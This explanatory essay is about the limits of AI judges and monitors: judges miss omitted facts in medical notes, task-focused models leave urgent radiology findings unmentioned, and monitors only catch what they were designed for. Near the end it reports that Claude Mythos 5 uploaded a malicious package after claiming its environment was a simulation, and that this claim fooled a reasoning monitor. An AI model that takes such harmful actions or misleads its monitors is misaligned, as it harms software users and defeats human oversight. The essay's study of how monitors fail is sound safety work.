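When a model reviews a document and reports no problem, a human reviewer needs to know which problems the model could have found. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this on notes of medical consultations. Doctors increasingly use AI "scribes" to draft these notes from the conversation. In three published audits, missing information made up 54% to 86% of all errors. A second model often checks the draft against the transcript.

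The researchers took complete notes and made a flawed copy of each by removing, adding or altering a fact. They then tested whether a model acting as judge scored the flawed copy below the complete note, which would happen half the time by chance. Across eight designs, the judges did so for 79% to 94% of the pairs with an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of those with a missing fact. When given one note at a time, as they would be in practice, none of the judges reliably flagged incomplete notes more often than complete ones.

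Fox and colleagues think that asking a model "is anything missing?" works poorly because a missing fact leaves no text to check. Rewording the question or taking votes from several judges didn't solve the problem. The model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript, then looked for each one in the note. The most sensitive version of this method flagged 36.9% of the incomplete notes and 6.2% of the complete ones.

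At those rates, a flag is much more informative than the absence of one. A flag multiplies the odds that a note is missing something by about six, while the absence of a flag divides them by only 1.5, compared with 9.5 for the machine in the first section. If 300 of 1,000 notes are incomplete, the method will leave 846 unflagged, and 189 of those (22%) will still lack a fact. A doctor who signs unflagged notes without reading them would be relying on a check that lowers the chance of a missing fact only from 30% to 22%.

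People may not share machine judges' apparent weakness at spotting missing information. In a planted-error study by Biro and colleagues (2025), doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. According to Fox and colleagues, the doctors caught missing information about as often as factual errors, but they reportedly found only about a quarter to a third of the errors. That rate alone doesn't measure automation bias, because they might have missed the same errors in a colleague's draft. But if machine judges are good at spotting wrong statements and poor at spotting gaps, doctors should spend more of their limited time looking for what the draft leaves out.

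A model can also fail to mention a danger it is able to recognise because its instructions were about something else. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four models 64 written radiology cases. Each case described a lump in the lung and a more urgent problem, such as a collapsed lung that was pressing on the heart. When asked to report all significant findings, the models mentioned the urgent problem nearly every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the lump, GPT-4o mentioned the urgent problem in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

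When told to report only the lump, no model mentioned the other problem. The models were arguably just following instructions, but Shin replies that people who overlook the unexpected in psychology experiments have also been told to attend to something else. For a reviewer, the cause matters little because the danger goes unreported either way. The size of the effect varies, and one leading model among the seven in the full study mostly reported the danger regardless of its instructions.

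When a monitor raises no flag, reviewers can therefore draw conclusions only about the events it was designed to detect. A monitor that checks for attempts to escape a test environment may not flag an agent that deletes a colleague's files. Similarly, the bomb-detection aid in the baggage experiments did not flag knives. Shin found that a separate model with an open-ended instruction recovered every omitted finding in a test of 24 cases. Running such a check over millions of transcripts would probably also produce many more false flags for people to read.

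The text a monitor reads can also mislead it. After its four incidents, Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three it had studied closely. Monitors that read the models' written reasoning caught two but missed the one that worried Anthropic most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was a simulation, and the monitor accepted this claim.

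A human reviewer who reads the model's reasoning first could make the same mistake. Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions, one at a time and without the earlier reasoning. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Reviewers might therefore do better if they looked at what an agent did before reading why it thought the action was harmless, but nobody seems to have tested this with people.
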